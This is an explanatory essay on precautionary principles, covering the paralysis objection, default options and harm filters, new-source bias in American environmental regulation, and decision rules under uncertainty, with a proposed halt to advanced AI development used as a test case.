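# Precautionary Principles, the Paralysis Objection and the Choice of Baseline, with an AI Halt as the Test Case

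## What precautionary principles say and what a baseline is

A precautionary principle is a rule that calls for protective action against a possible serious harm before science has established the harm. Philosophers often use the plural because governments and campaigners have written many such rules, which require different things. People follow the same basic idea when they wear seat belts on journeys that will almost certainly end without a crash. They also buy smoke alarms and insurance, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) before attacking the principle.

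Much of the argument for making this a public rule rests on cases in which regulators waited too long. Asbestos is a standard example, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. For years regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved the link to lung disease, and by the time the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. According to the ethicist Monika Bobbert's *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective* (2025), the first clear warnings date from 1898, and protective measures followed only half a century later, bit by bit.

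One origin of the principle is the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* of the 1970s; *Vorsorge* means taking care beforehand. The West German government's first environmental programme, in 1971, called for preventing damage through precaution and planning instead of reacting to it, and a 1974 law on air pollution and other emissions named precaution among its purposes. In 1976 the government made the principle one of the guiding ideas of its environmental policy, according to the German environment agency's *Precautionary principle* (Umweltbundesamt, 2021). The agency distinguishes precaution from the older duty to avert danger, which applies when damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution starts earlier, while knowledge is still incomplete. Plausible or serious signs of a risk are enough for the state to act, and whoever causes the risk must then refute them. The possible responses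 range from gathering information to an outright ban.

The idea spread from Germany. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea adopted a version of it to guide how they regulated pollutants, and by 2003 at least fourteen international documents contained some variant.

### Damage, knowledge and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson identified a structure common to all these wordings. Turner and Hartzell set out and build on this structure in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). Every version has a damage condition (the harm an activity might do), a knowledge condition (how much we must know about the causal link between the activity and the harm) and a remedy (what to do about it). If an activity meets both conditions, the remedy follows. Changing any one part produces a different principle, sometimes a very different one.

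Three texts recur in the dispute. The UN General Assembly adopted the *World Charter for Nature* (1982) by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. A conference of governments in Rio de Janeiro produced the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists who met at a foundation's headquarters in Wisconsin wrote the Wingspread Statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998).

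| Text | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter, paragraph 11(b) | "a significant risk to nature" | potential adverse effects "are not fully understood" | the activities "should not proceed" |
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | "lack of full scientific certainty" | do not use the uncertainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" |
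| Wingspread Statement | "threats of harm to human health or the environment" | some causal links "are not fully established scientifically" | take "precautionary measures"; the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof |

The World Charter has the most definite remedy of the three, a graded scheme in its paragraph 11. Activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature are to be avoided outright. Activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature require an exhaustive examination first, and their proponents must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If the examination leaves the possible effects unclear, the activity must not proceed, apparently however large the benefits might be. The damage condition covers only nature, so it excludes harm to people from *not* going ahead.

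Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is much milder. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions can still comply with it, as long as their reason isn't scientific uncertainty. A government could cite cost, for instance. The wording makes this easy because it covers only cost-effective measures, and states need only act "according to their capabilities".

The Wingspread statement sets the lowest bar for damage, since any harm to health or the environment counts, and its remedy could be nearly anything. Turner and Hartzell note that a "precautionary measure" might mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting its size or arranging to repair it afterwards. Protecting health may also conflict with protecting the environment. Genetically modified crops, for example, might feed hungry people but damage ecosystems. The principle's scope also depends on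 how much evidence is needed to establish a threat. If the slightest indication is enough, every risky activity counts as a threat of harm, but if the standard is high, the principle stops applying in the uncertain cases for which people wanted it. The statement also requires those who apply the principle to examine the full range of alternatives, including "no action".

### Weak and strong versions

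The weak version of the principle holds only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Rio is the usual example. The strong version, found in both the World Charter and Wingspread, requires precautions or puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The legal scholar Noah Sachs defines it carefully in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). On his account, regulation should presumptively apply to any activity or product that poses serious threats to health or the environment, even when scientists do not fully understand the threats, and the proponent of the activity has the burden of overcoming that presumption.

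American law places the burden of proof on the regulator in some cases and on the company in others. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when Sachs wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. Drug companies must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before they can sell a new medicine, and Sachs counts that review as an existing example of strong precaution.

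Julian Morris, quoted in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle* (2022), defines the strong version as "take no action unless you are certain that it will do no harm", a test hardly any action would pass. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the demand for absolute certainty as a common misreading. On its account, an activity's proponent has to prove safety up to some threshold, and the dispute is about where that threshold lies. Sachs even allows that a legislature could set the threshold as a cost-benefit test, with the company bearing the burden of proof. The weak version provokes much less argument. The philosopher Daniel Steel reports in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that its critics mostly complain that it is true but trivial.

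Precautionary principles also differ in function. Some are decision rules, which select an option. Others are rules about evidence. For instance, toxicologists usually divide a dose that animals tolerate by 100 to get an acceptable dose for humans, and many writers hold that a regulator should prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. Others are rules of procedure, such as Wingspread's requirement of an open and democratic process. Steel reads the Rio wording as a "meta" rule, which excludes any decision method that uncertainty can bring to a standstill but leaves open which of the remaining methods to use. A rule about evidence may help a government judge how seriously to take a warning about AI, but the government needs a decision rule to choose between stopping and going on, and the problems with precaution arise from decision rules.

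### Uncertainty and maximin

Decision theorists speak of *risk* when a person knows the possible outcomes of each option and can assign them probabilities, as in roulette. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, the person knows the possible outcomes but cannot assign them any probabilities. Some authors use "uncertainty" more loosely, for cases where the probabilities are partial or imprecise. When the person doesn't know all the possible outcomes, the usual word is *ignorance*.

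Under risk, when the probabilities of outcomes are known, the standard method is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This method can't be used without probabilities. The oldest candidate for a precautionary substitute is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example, in which higher numbers are better.

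| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 | **6** |
| Option B | 15 | 5 | 5 |

A is the maximin choice, because its worst outcome is 6 and B's is 5. But A yields 8 units less than B in Scenario 1 and only one unit more in Scenario 2. If Scenario 1 has a probability of 0.99, the expected value of A is 6.99 and that of B is 14.90. A has the higher expected value only if the probability of Scenario 2 is above eight ninths. Maximin is therefore a poor rule for choices in general, and its defenders have looked for the special circumstances in which it makes sense. Stephen Gardiner's 2006 version, for example, applies only where the rejected options threaten something unacceptable. Maximin also cannot rank two options whose worst outcomes are equally bad.

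*Minimax regret*, another rule with a claim to be precautionary, can lead to the opposite choice from maximin. It minimises the largest gap between what one gets and the best one could have got in the same scenario. Sven Ove Hansson described a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, might make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail, and in every case the chemical will do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. The worst case is −17 with iron acetate and −12 without it, so under maximin one leaves the lake alone. The largest gap is 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, which occurs if the chemical would have saved the lake, so under minimax regret one adds it. Hansson thinks maximin captures precaution,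 since precaution means avoiding the worst. Chisholm and Clarke had earlier favoured minimax regret, which gives some weight to lost benefits.

Neither calculation depends on one of the options being called "do nothing", since that option is a row of numbers like the other. In many versions of the precautionary principle, however, that label matters a great deal.

### Baselines

The paralysis objection, which Sunstein made famous, is that every option, including inaction, carries some risk of serious harm, so a strong precautionary principle forbids them all. To give guidance, a version of the principle has to privilege something, so that it no longer counts equally against every option. Whatever it privileges is its *baseline*, and there are two kinds of baseline.

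A *default option* is the option that people treat as "not acting", and its risks do not trigger the principle. For example, a walker leaves an unfamiliar mushroom in the ground because eating it might be fatal, and does not weigh the risk of going without lunch. In drug licensing, the default is that a new medicine stays off the market. Patients may die while they wait for it, but those deaths do not trigger the demand for proof, which falls on the company that wants to sell the medicine. What the principle recommends therefore depends on which option counts as not acting, and that is often a matter of convention. Steel notes that a government agency also acts when it enacts a regulation.

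A *harm filter* restricts which harms trigger the principle. For example, a household may insure its home against fire but not insure its plates, because it thinks only ruinous losses call for precaution. The words "serious or irreversible" in the Rio Declaration's damage condition are a harm filter, which the Wingspread Statement lacks.

A filter gives guidance in a choice between two options only if exactly one of them carries a harm that passes it. If neither does, the principle forbids neither option. If both do, it forbids both, and the paralysis returns. The household's filter works because the premium is a small, certain loss, while going without insurance could mean ruin. If the premium were large enough to bankrupt the family, "avoid ruin" would rule out both buying the policy and not buying it.

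Adjusting the filter does not reliably fix such cases. Martin Peterson proposed in 2003 that a decision-maker should strike out any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. If every option has a tiny chance of such an outcome, this rule excludes them all. A more extreme level might readmit one option, but it might equally readmit all of them, and then the rule no longer distinguishes between them. The knowledge condition is not a reliable fix either. Some defenders would ignore any threat whose evidence falls below a set threshold, but Steel replies that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence for the precaution's own harms meets that threshold.

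### The AI halt as a test

An *AI halt* is an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI. It can be a pause with an end date, a halt that lasts until safety is proven, or a permanent ban.

Some developers' policies already contain the conditional form, though nobody enforces it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers on, among other things, whether their own policies would put development on hold until adequate safeguards were in place. The four best, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" at critical capability thresholds. Meta also made a clear commitment to stop, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so its baseline for measuring danger was in effect what existing technology already made possible.

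Enforced AI halts have so far only been proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a plan for a worldwide halt that might last for decades. Its argument fits Manson's structure closely. The damage would threaten everyone, wherever the superintelligence is built. The state of knowledge is that researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. The remedy is a set of conservative limits that take effect before anyone has trained a dangerous system. The word "premature" in the title suggests a conditional halt, since it allows for a time when development would no longer be too early.

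An AI halt is a much harder case than the ones governments wrote their precautionary rules for. Bobbert observes that in areas where the principle is well established, such as food, chemicals and emissions, the remedy is typically to withhold or recall a product or shut down a facility, and causes and consequences are relatively straightforward. Keeping a new food dye off the shelves seldom puts anyone in grave danger. With advanced AI, people fear grave harm both from halting and from continuing. Those who want a halt fear that developers will lose control of their systems, with human extinction as the worst outcome. Those who oppose one fear that people will die of diseases that better AI would have helped to cure, or that a government will secretly break the agreement and gain lasting power over the others.

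The form of the halt also matters here, because it can affect which harms pass the filter. A filter that admits only irreversible losses of whole technologies would admit the permanent loss of a cure but not a six-month delay to it.

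## 1970s to 1990s: stricter rules for new risks than for old ones

Many of the American health, safety and environmental statutes of the 1970s required a new source of danger to pass an official test before anyone could use it, but allowed an old source to stay in use until a regulator built a case against it. In effect, these laws took the existing world as their baseline, long before philosophers argued about which baseline to use. *New-source bias* means treating a new source of risk more strictly than an old source that is equally dangerous.

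The classic account is Peter Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983), which distinguishes two procedures. Under *standard setting*, people can carry on an activity until an agency tells them how to do it more safely. Under *screening*, they need a licence before they start. Congress generally chose standard setting for old risks and screening for new ones. It set standards for cars and for burning coal, but required approval for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Individual agencies also treated old and new risks differently. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, screened new pesticides and mostly left the old ones alone.

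### Standard setting and screening

The choice of procedure affects the result in at least four ways.

| | Standard setting (old risks) | Screening (new risks) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | The agency must show a significant risk | The applicant must show that the product is acceptably safe |
| Who pays for the evidence | The agency | The applicant |
| Who bears the cost of delay | Not the firm, which puts off the expense of complying | The applicant, who earns nothing in the meantime |
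| Whether cost counts | Nearly always | Rarely |

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, had planned to bar employers from introducing any chemical that caused cancer in test animals, unless they could prove that exposure was safe. Its limit on benzene reflected the same thinking, but in the benzene case of 1980 the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the agency, which had to show that its limit would reduce a "significant risk". Huber points out that nobody would ask this of a screening agency. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turns down a new food additive, it need only say that it doesn't know whether the additive is safe. Scientists often can't show either that a substance is safe or that it is dangerous, and in those cases an old substance stays in use while a new one is kept out.

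The cost of testing can keep even a harmless product off the market. If the tests for a pesticide licence cost $20 million and the manufacturer expects to earn $19 million from the product, it won't apply, however safe the pesticide is. The expense also favours large products, since one licence for a 1,000-megawatt nuclear plant costs less than two licences for 500-megawatt plants. Manufacturers likewise prefer a pesticide that kills nearly every insect to one that kills a single pest. Delay adds to the expense, because the patent keeps running while the agency deliberates.

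The law required OSHA's standards to be "feasible". In the cotton-dust case of 1981, the Supreme Court ruled that the benefits of a standard did not have to exceed its costs, but that the expense must not threaten the industry as a whole. It upheld a standard under which, by OSHA's estimate, 15% of textile workers would still get byssinosis, a lung disease caused by cotton dust. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, could withhold a reactor licence without considering the economic effects, and Huber thought the law might even forbid it to consider them.

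### Losses without visible victims

Huber argued that Congress treated new risks more strictly because it thought keeping out a new risk was cheaper than reducing an old one. Cleaning up an existing industry takes money, and it angers both the owners and the customers who are used to the product. Keeping out a new product only forgoes the benefits it would have brought, though these can be large. Huber's example is patients in the United States who waited years for drugs that other countries had already approved. But people who miss out on a product usually don't know it, so they don't complain to their representatives. Huber doubted that the stricter treatment came from people knowing less about new risks, since regulators also lacked information about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. Sunstein later added a psychological explanation, loss aversion.

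Established firms also have a reason to favour this arrangement. Stavins (2005) explains in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* that strict rules for newcomers protect existing firms from competition. Owners of existing equipment can organise, too. In the 1960s, Californian motorists successfully fought a plan to make them fit pollution controls to the cars they already had, while buyers of the next decade's cars had no comparable lobby.

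Huber's most serious charge is that the bias can make life more dangerous overall. Most new products replace old ones, so the effect of a ban depends on what people use instead. The United States banned the sweeteners cyclamates and kept saccharin, while Canada did the reverse, so one country had presumably banned the safer product. Once the FDA had found that both could cause cancer, it had no legal power to consider which was worse. It also banned a plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. The alternative was glass, and exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year before plastic ones came in. Huber wanted a single agency to regulate all the products that do the same job, with the old product as the benchmark. A new sweetener would then only have to be safer than saccharin.

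These examples show that a ban *can* raise total risk. Huber made the stronger claim that new technologies are almost always safer than the ones they replace, but a handful of examples is weak support for it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a counterexample. They replaced poisonous and flammable refrigerants from about 1930 and made kitchens much safer. Chemists did not warn until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, so a comparison with the old refrigerants before then would have favoured CFCs.

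Two later books extended the case against using novelty as a baseline. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the demand for "trial without error", which forbids trying anything until someone can guarantee it will do no harm. He argued that societies discover dangers by trying things and correcting their mistakes, and that the wealth they gain in the process also makes them safer. Trial and error works best when the mistakes are small enough to correct. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener gave regulators a method for handling the substitution problem. For every measure, the regulator lists the "target risk" it should reduce and the "countervailing risks" it creates, and asks whether these are of the same kind and fall on the same people. For instance, banning one pesticide may protect wildlife but harm farm workers if the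 replacement is more poisonous to them.

### New Source Review

Economists have measured the effects of new-source bias most closely in the American electricity industry. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments set strict emission limits for new power plants and largely exempted existing ones. Under the New Source Review programme, a company must obtain a permit before building a plant and must install up-to-date pollution controls. An old plant loses its exemption, known as grandfathering, only if the owner makes a "major modification" that increases emissions. Routine maintenance doesn't count. Congress probably expected the exemption to be temporary, since many of the plants were near retirement. But Bruce Huber notes in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (2011) that many owners extended the plants' lives instead. In *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016), published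 in The Regulatory Review, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke blame the exemption for lasting damage to public health.

A simplified version of a model in Stavins's review explains why owners kept their old machines. In this version, there is no interest, a machine costs $50 million, and its upkeep starts at zero and rises steadily by $1 million a year. An owner retires the machine when upkeep exceeds revenue, and competition keeps revenue just high enough to cover the purchase and upkeep of a new machine. Each machine therefore earns $10 million a year and lasts ten years, so its total revenue of $100 million covers $50 million of upkeep and the purchase price. If a pollution rule then adds $22 million to the price of new machines only, nobody will build one until revenue reaches $12 million a year, which makes a machine worth running for 12 years. The exempt old machines earn the higher revenue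 too, so their owners also run them for 12 years, without having paid for the controls.

*What's Old Is New* (Hsu 2006) cites an estimate that a full set of controls raised the cost of a 600-megawatt coal plant from about $600 million to $750 million, so an exemption was worth at least $150 million to the plant's owner. Of the 263 coal plants that came under a further set of amendments in 1990, only ten closed in the following decade, even though natural gas was cheap.

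Statistical studies have consistently found that the exemption delayed replacement. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, whose 1993 study Stavins reviews, found that environmental regulation between 1969 and 1983 made power plants more than 22% older than they would otherwise have been. In 2000 Becker and Henderson found a similar effect in the chemical industry, where exemptions kept unprofitable old plants in business. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent estimate, based on differences between state rules on sulphur dioxide. The exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retirement in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, half of a group of boilers would be retired after about 43 years with the exemption, compared with 17 years without it.

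Findings on pollution are less consistent. Maloney and Brady concluded in 1988 that delayed retirement had held back environmental improvement, and Bruce Huber reports their estimate as 27% more pollution than in states without such exemptions. Nelson and colleagues, however, mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions. Stavins offers a possible reason: new coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so they may have been no cleaner than the plants they would have replaced. Huber also cites the Nelson study as evidence that regulation reduced total emissions. This is compatible with Maloney and Brady's conclusion, because strict limits on new plants may cut pollution by more than the ageing of old ones adds.

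Owners also had a reason to run their exempt plants more. Plants built after the 1977 amendments had to use scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from smoke, which were expensive to operate. A 1993 study by Stanton confirmed that utilities shifted production towards older plants without scrubbers. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that each exempt boiler ran about 1,150 extra hours a year. They also estimate that the additional sulphur dioxide from later retirement, heavier use and higher emission rates did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year.

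The perverse effect was temporary for cars, which wear out faster than power plants. Gruenspecht estimated in 1982 that stricter American standards for new cars would reduce new-car sales by 2% to 5% over five years, because some drivers would keep their old cars longer. Carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1% higher over the first four years than without the new standards, but 4.5% lower by 1990.

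Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, add that an exemption becomes more valuable if the owner can modernise the plant without losing it. Agencies and companies fought for decades over which work counted as maintenance and which as modification. The Bush administration then adopted a rule under which work costing less than 20% of the original plant generally counted as routine. Nash and Revesz accept that the administration's reforms encouraged some useful modernisation, but argue that they discouraged improvements that owners would otherwise have made.

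All this is strong evidence against exempting things because of their age, but weaker evidence against caution towards unfamiliar technology. The risk from a newly built coal plant was familiar, because the plant gave off the same pollutant as an old one, sulphur dioxide, and regulators knew its effects.

### The cost of changing what already exists

Some exemptions for old sources still make sense. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, imagines a factory that installed an approved scrubber five years ago. A better and cheaper model has since come on the market. Suppose it costs $10 million and prevents $15 million of harm. If the old scrubber already prevents $9 million of harm, replacing it would prevent only $6 million more, which is less than the price. The law should then require the new model in new factories and let the old factory keep its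 scrubber.

This argument applies only to precautions that last. Inspecting a waste tank for leaks three times a week costs an old firm as much as a new one, so there is no reason to set different schedules for them. The argument also doesn't justify the exemption for old power plants. Shavell finds that exemption hard to justify, mainly because it lasted so long and let owners substantially rebuild highly polluting plants without losing it. Nash and Revesz likewise reject open-ended exemptions as unfair.

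Shavell's defence depends on the expense of replacing old equipment, so it gives no reason to think that new things are more dangerous. Supporting that claim requires an argument about what people know.

### Unfavourable surprises

If millions of people have used a technology for decades, its quick and obvious harms will have shown up by now, although slow harms like those of asbestos may not have. An untried technology has no such track record, and an ordinary risk assessment includes only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

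In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) turn this thought into a formal argument. A regulator must decide whether to approve a project that looks worthwhile despite some modest known risks. A study would reveal a much worse hazard that the regulator has not imagined. The regulator calculates that the study would be a waste of money, because it would approve the project under every possibility it has considered. It therefore approves the project without a study.

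A wiser regulator can't list the missing possibilities either, but it remembers earlier decisions that went wrong for reasons nobody had considered. It can infer that it may be overlooking something this time too. Grant and Quiggin call this *historical induction*. The table compares three policies using invented numbers and assumes that the study always finds any hidden hazard.

| Policy | No hidden hazard | Hidden hazard | Average, if the hazard has a 20% chance |
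|---|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 6 | −50 | −5.2 |
| Study first, and stop if it finds the hazard | 5 | −1 | 3.8 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regulator can't work out the last column because it doesn't know the size of the hazard or its probability. An outside observer who knew both could work it out and judge which rule of thumb serves the regulator best. Under Grant and Quiggin's strong form of the precautionary principle, the regulator avoids every plan that is open to unfavourable surprises. It therefore rejects the project, which is better than blind approval in this example. But the strong form also rules out the study, because the agency might spend 1 unit and end up with nothing. The modified form allows a risky plan if it includes a *fallback option*, a way of stopping that limits the loss to less than the expected gain. An observer would prefer the modified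 form as long as a surprise is less likely than not.

The argument also supports screening. When a company keeps the profits of a project and the public suffers the damage, the company has no incentive to pay for a study that could only produce reasons for rejection. If the regulator refuses to approve anything without a study, the company has to pay for one or drop the project. This requirement leads to a study only when the profits exceed the study's cost, so Huber's $19 million pesticide still goes untested, even if it would be worth far more than that to farmers.

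Both forms require a "secure" option, one that is not open to surprises. Grant and Quiggin state this demanding assumption openly. In their example the secure option is rejection, which always yields zero. They concede that without such an option, there may be no decision that satisfies the principle, as its critics say.

The unforeseen outcomes must also be mostly bad. Grant and Quiggin think experience will normally support this where people invoke the principle. Huber draws the opposite lesson from the history of vaccination, which some people in the nineteenth century wanted to ban. A ban would have prevented the eradication of smallpox, a benefit that hardly anyone in that debate can have foreseen. Whether bad surprises outnumber good ones surely varies by field, and neither side offers a count.

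Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, add one state to the list of foreseen ones, to stand for everything that isn't on the list, and give it a weight between 0 and 1. The decision-maker doesn't know how each option would fare in that state, but she sets limits on how much better the safe option might do there. If she compares weighted totals, she should choose the safe option when its *smallest* possible advantage in the unforeseen state, times the weight, is at least as large as its disadvantage in the foreseen ones. With a weight of 0.1 and a known disadvantage of 6, that smallest advantage must be at least 60. Under minimax regret, the *largest* possible advantage can decide the choice, so the safe option is easier to justify. Under either rule, the choice depends on limits she must assume for a state she cannot describe.

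### What novelty can justify

The lack of a track record is a good reason to test something before many people depend on it, and to make whoever profits from it pay for the tests and prove that it meets some safety threshold. A trial that can be stopped can reveal hidden benefits as well as hazards, so even someone who expects pleasant surprises has reason to allow it. Justifying a permanent ban would also require assuming that keeping the new thing out is safe.

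That premise can fail when the existing state of affairs is changing or dangerous. *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle* (Quiggin, 2013) shows this with climate policy. If the status quo means the policies already in force, it is the most dangerous choice, because continued emissions could trigger methane releases or other effects that nobody has modelled. Quiggin therefore treats whichever option is free of surprises, if there is one, as the status quo. Here he takes that option to be stabilising the climate. He estimates that cutting emissions by 90% between 2010 and 2050 would cost roughly 3% of national income, about one year's growth, and he thinks this estimate is unlikely to be far off.

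A critic could reply that nobody had ever decarbonised a whole economy, so doing it might also bring surprises. The dispute would then be about which option people understand better, and the age of the options would not settle it. With AI, people even dispute whether building it or halting it is the novel risk. Either way, the regulator has to count the harms of leaving things as they are, including those from the coal plant that stays open because its replacement costs too much.

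## 2002 to 2006: the argument that precaution forbids every option

A regulator who counts the harms of leaving things as they are, as well as the harms of changing them, often finds serious risks on every side. The paralysis objection turns this into a proof of three lines:

1. The principle forbids any option that might cause serious harm.
2. Every option, including inaction, might cause serious harm.
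3. Therefore the principle forbids every option.

The reasoning is valid, so a defender of the principle has to change a premise. A rule that forbids every option is logically consistent, but nobody can obey it, because anyone facing a choice has to take one of the options, even if that is only waiting.

The critic needs only a weaker version of premise 2, that every option in the choice at hand might cause serious harm. Many everyday choices aren't like that. The walker who leaves the strange mushroom alone risks nothing worse than hunger, so the principle gives her a clear answer. The dispute is therefore about how often public decisions also have an option with no risk of serious harm.

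Each of the usual ways to avoid this conclusion changes a premise. The table applies them to a country that must choose between nuclear and coal power.

| Escape | Altered premise | Result for reactors and coal |
|---|---|---|
| Default option | 1: The principle forbids any *departure from the default* that might cause serious harm | If coal is the default, it forbids reactors. If reactors are the default, it forbids coal |
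| Harm filter | 1: The principle forbids any option that might cause *catastrophic* harm | It forbids reactors because of meltdowns, and also coal if climate change counts as a catastrophe |
| Higher evidence threshold | 2: "Might" now means "might, *on good evidence*", so the premise is less often true | It forbids coal, because the evidence that coal smoke kills is good. It permits reactors if the evidence of a serious accident falls short |

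A high threshold can favour the newer technology, as in the last row, because harms are easiest to document for things people have used for a long time.

### Merely possible catastrophes

In 2002 Manson used the argument against a rule he called the *catastrophe principle*. Under this rule, as Turner and Hartzell restate it, the mere possibility that an activity will have catastrophic effects is reason enough to impose a remedy. Manson compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in the Christian God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. The "many gods" objection to the wager is that other gods are possible too. One might reward people who believe only what the evidence supports and punish those who adopt a belief to avoid hell, so if mere possibility counts, belief is as dangerous as unbelief.

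Remedies face the same difficulty. Burning fossil fuels might, through some chain of events, end human life. But giving them up might cause an economic collapse, then a nuclear war, and then a nuclear winter that kills everyone. The second story is far-fetched, but the catastrophe principle applies to any catastrophe that is possible. Calculating expected values doesn't help if one treats extinction as infinitely bad. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite loss, so a one-in-ten chance of extinction counts the same as a one-in-ten-billion chance.

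The rule would never apply if a defender limited it to remedies that can't lead to a catastrophe of their own, because under such a loose standard of possibility every remedy could lead to one.

In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) answered earlier versions of this argument by McKinney (1996) and Manson (1999). They agreed that a rule triggered by the mere possibility of harm would be absurd, since it would forbid both taking tomorrow off work and going in, either of which might somehow start a world war. But they found no authoritative text that required precautions without any particular evidence of a hazard.

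They imagine a food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, that gives each consumer a lifetime cancer risk of one in 10<sup>19</sup>. Even if everyone alive ate it, the chance of a single case would be below one in a billion. According to the critics, a precautionary regulator would have to ban it. Sandin and colleagues offer two ways to avoid this. Legislators can state how much evidence a threat requires, as Sweden did in 1985 when its chemicals law required a "reasonable scientific foundation". Alternatively, the regulator can adopt a *de minimis* rule, which first discards every scenario whose probability falls below a fixed level. A precautionary regulator would set that level lower than other regulators would. The FDA adopted the idea in the early 1980s as a reason not to enforce a law that banned all cancer-causing additives, however small the risk.

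A *de minimis* rule requires less information than an expected-value calculation, since the regulator only needs to know whether a probability is above or below the threshold. Under Knightian uncertainty the regulator may not know even that. An evidence requirement is easier to apply in such cases, and it rules out the nuclear winter and day-off-work examples. It doesn't help when there is respectable evidence of serious harm on both sides.

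### Arsenic, medicines and reactors

Sunstein built his case on examples of that kind. He stipulates that the strong principle applies only to risks with some scientific plausibility, so one person's unsupported worry isn't enough, but he sets the threshold very low. Once a risk passes it, the principle creates something like a presumption in favour of strict controls, even if the evidence is speculative and the controls are expensive. He argues that the controls usually create risks that pass the same threshold.

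For example, the Clinton administration wanted to lower the legal limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. This would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives, or about $1.8 million to $40 million per life. Sunstein adds that the expense might also kill people, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of the argument, cites estimates of one extra death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that a regulation costs. The table subtracts those deaths from the lives saved.

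| Yearly deaths caused by the expense | Net lives saved if the limit saves 5 | Net lives saved if the limit saves 112 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 112 |
| 4 (one per $50 million) | 1 | 108 |
| 13 (one per $15 million) | −8 | 99 |
| 29 (one per $7 million) | −24 | 83 |

The link between regulatory costs and deaths is disputed, and Sunstein doesn't endorse any of the figures. The economists Portney and Stavins, whom he cites, thought such deaths possible but unlikely. His argument requires only that reasonable people believe in the link, because the strong principle, as he defines it, applies even when the evidence is speculative.

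A stricter limit might also directly increase some people's exposure to arsenic. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said in 2001 that in parts of the West and Midwest the cost of removing arsenic had forced water companies to close. Their customers then dug wells, whose water was even worse. Arsenic occurs naturally there at 700 parts per billion or more.

The strong principle forbids both the old limit, which might lead to 112 deaths a year, and the new one. Maximin, by contrast, favours the new limit, because its worst case is 29 deaths and the old limit's is 112, if we leave the wells aside and use the highest estimate of deaths from the expense. Sunstein concedes that choosing the least bad worst case is sometimes sensible when nobody can assign probabilities, but he thinks that anyone who means this rule should defend it by name. He also objects that it would draw money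 towards the least understood risks, because worst-case assumptions inflate them, and that regulators often do better to find out the probabilities.

In drug approval, precaution is dangerous because of the *lost benefit* to patients who are waiting for a good medicine. Genetically modified food raises the same problem, because it could be cheaper and healthier than ordinary food. *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms* (Ahteensuu, 2007) quotes an example from Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005). In 2002 Zambia refused thousands of tons of American maize because some of it was probably genetically modified. The World Health Organization predicted that at least 35,000 Zambians would starve if the country couldn't find more maize.

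A ban on nuclear power creates a *substitute risk*, because the country may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1989 ban on most asbestos products raised a similar problem, and a court objected that many of the likely substitutes also caused cancer.

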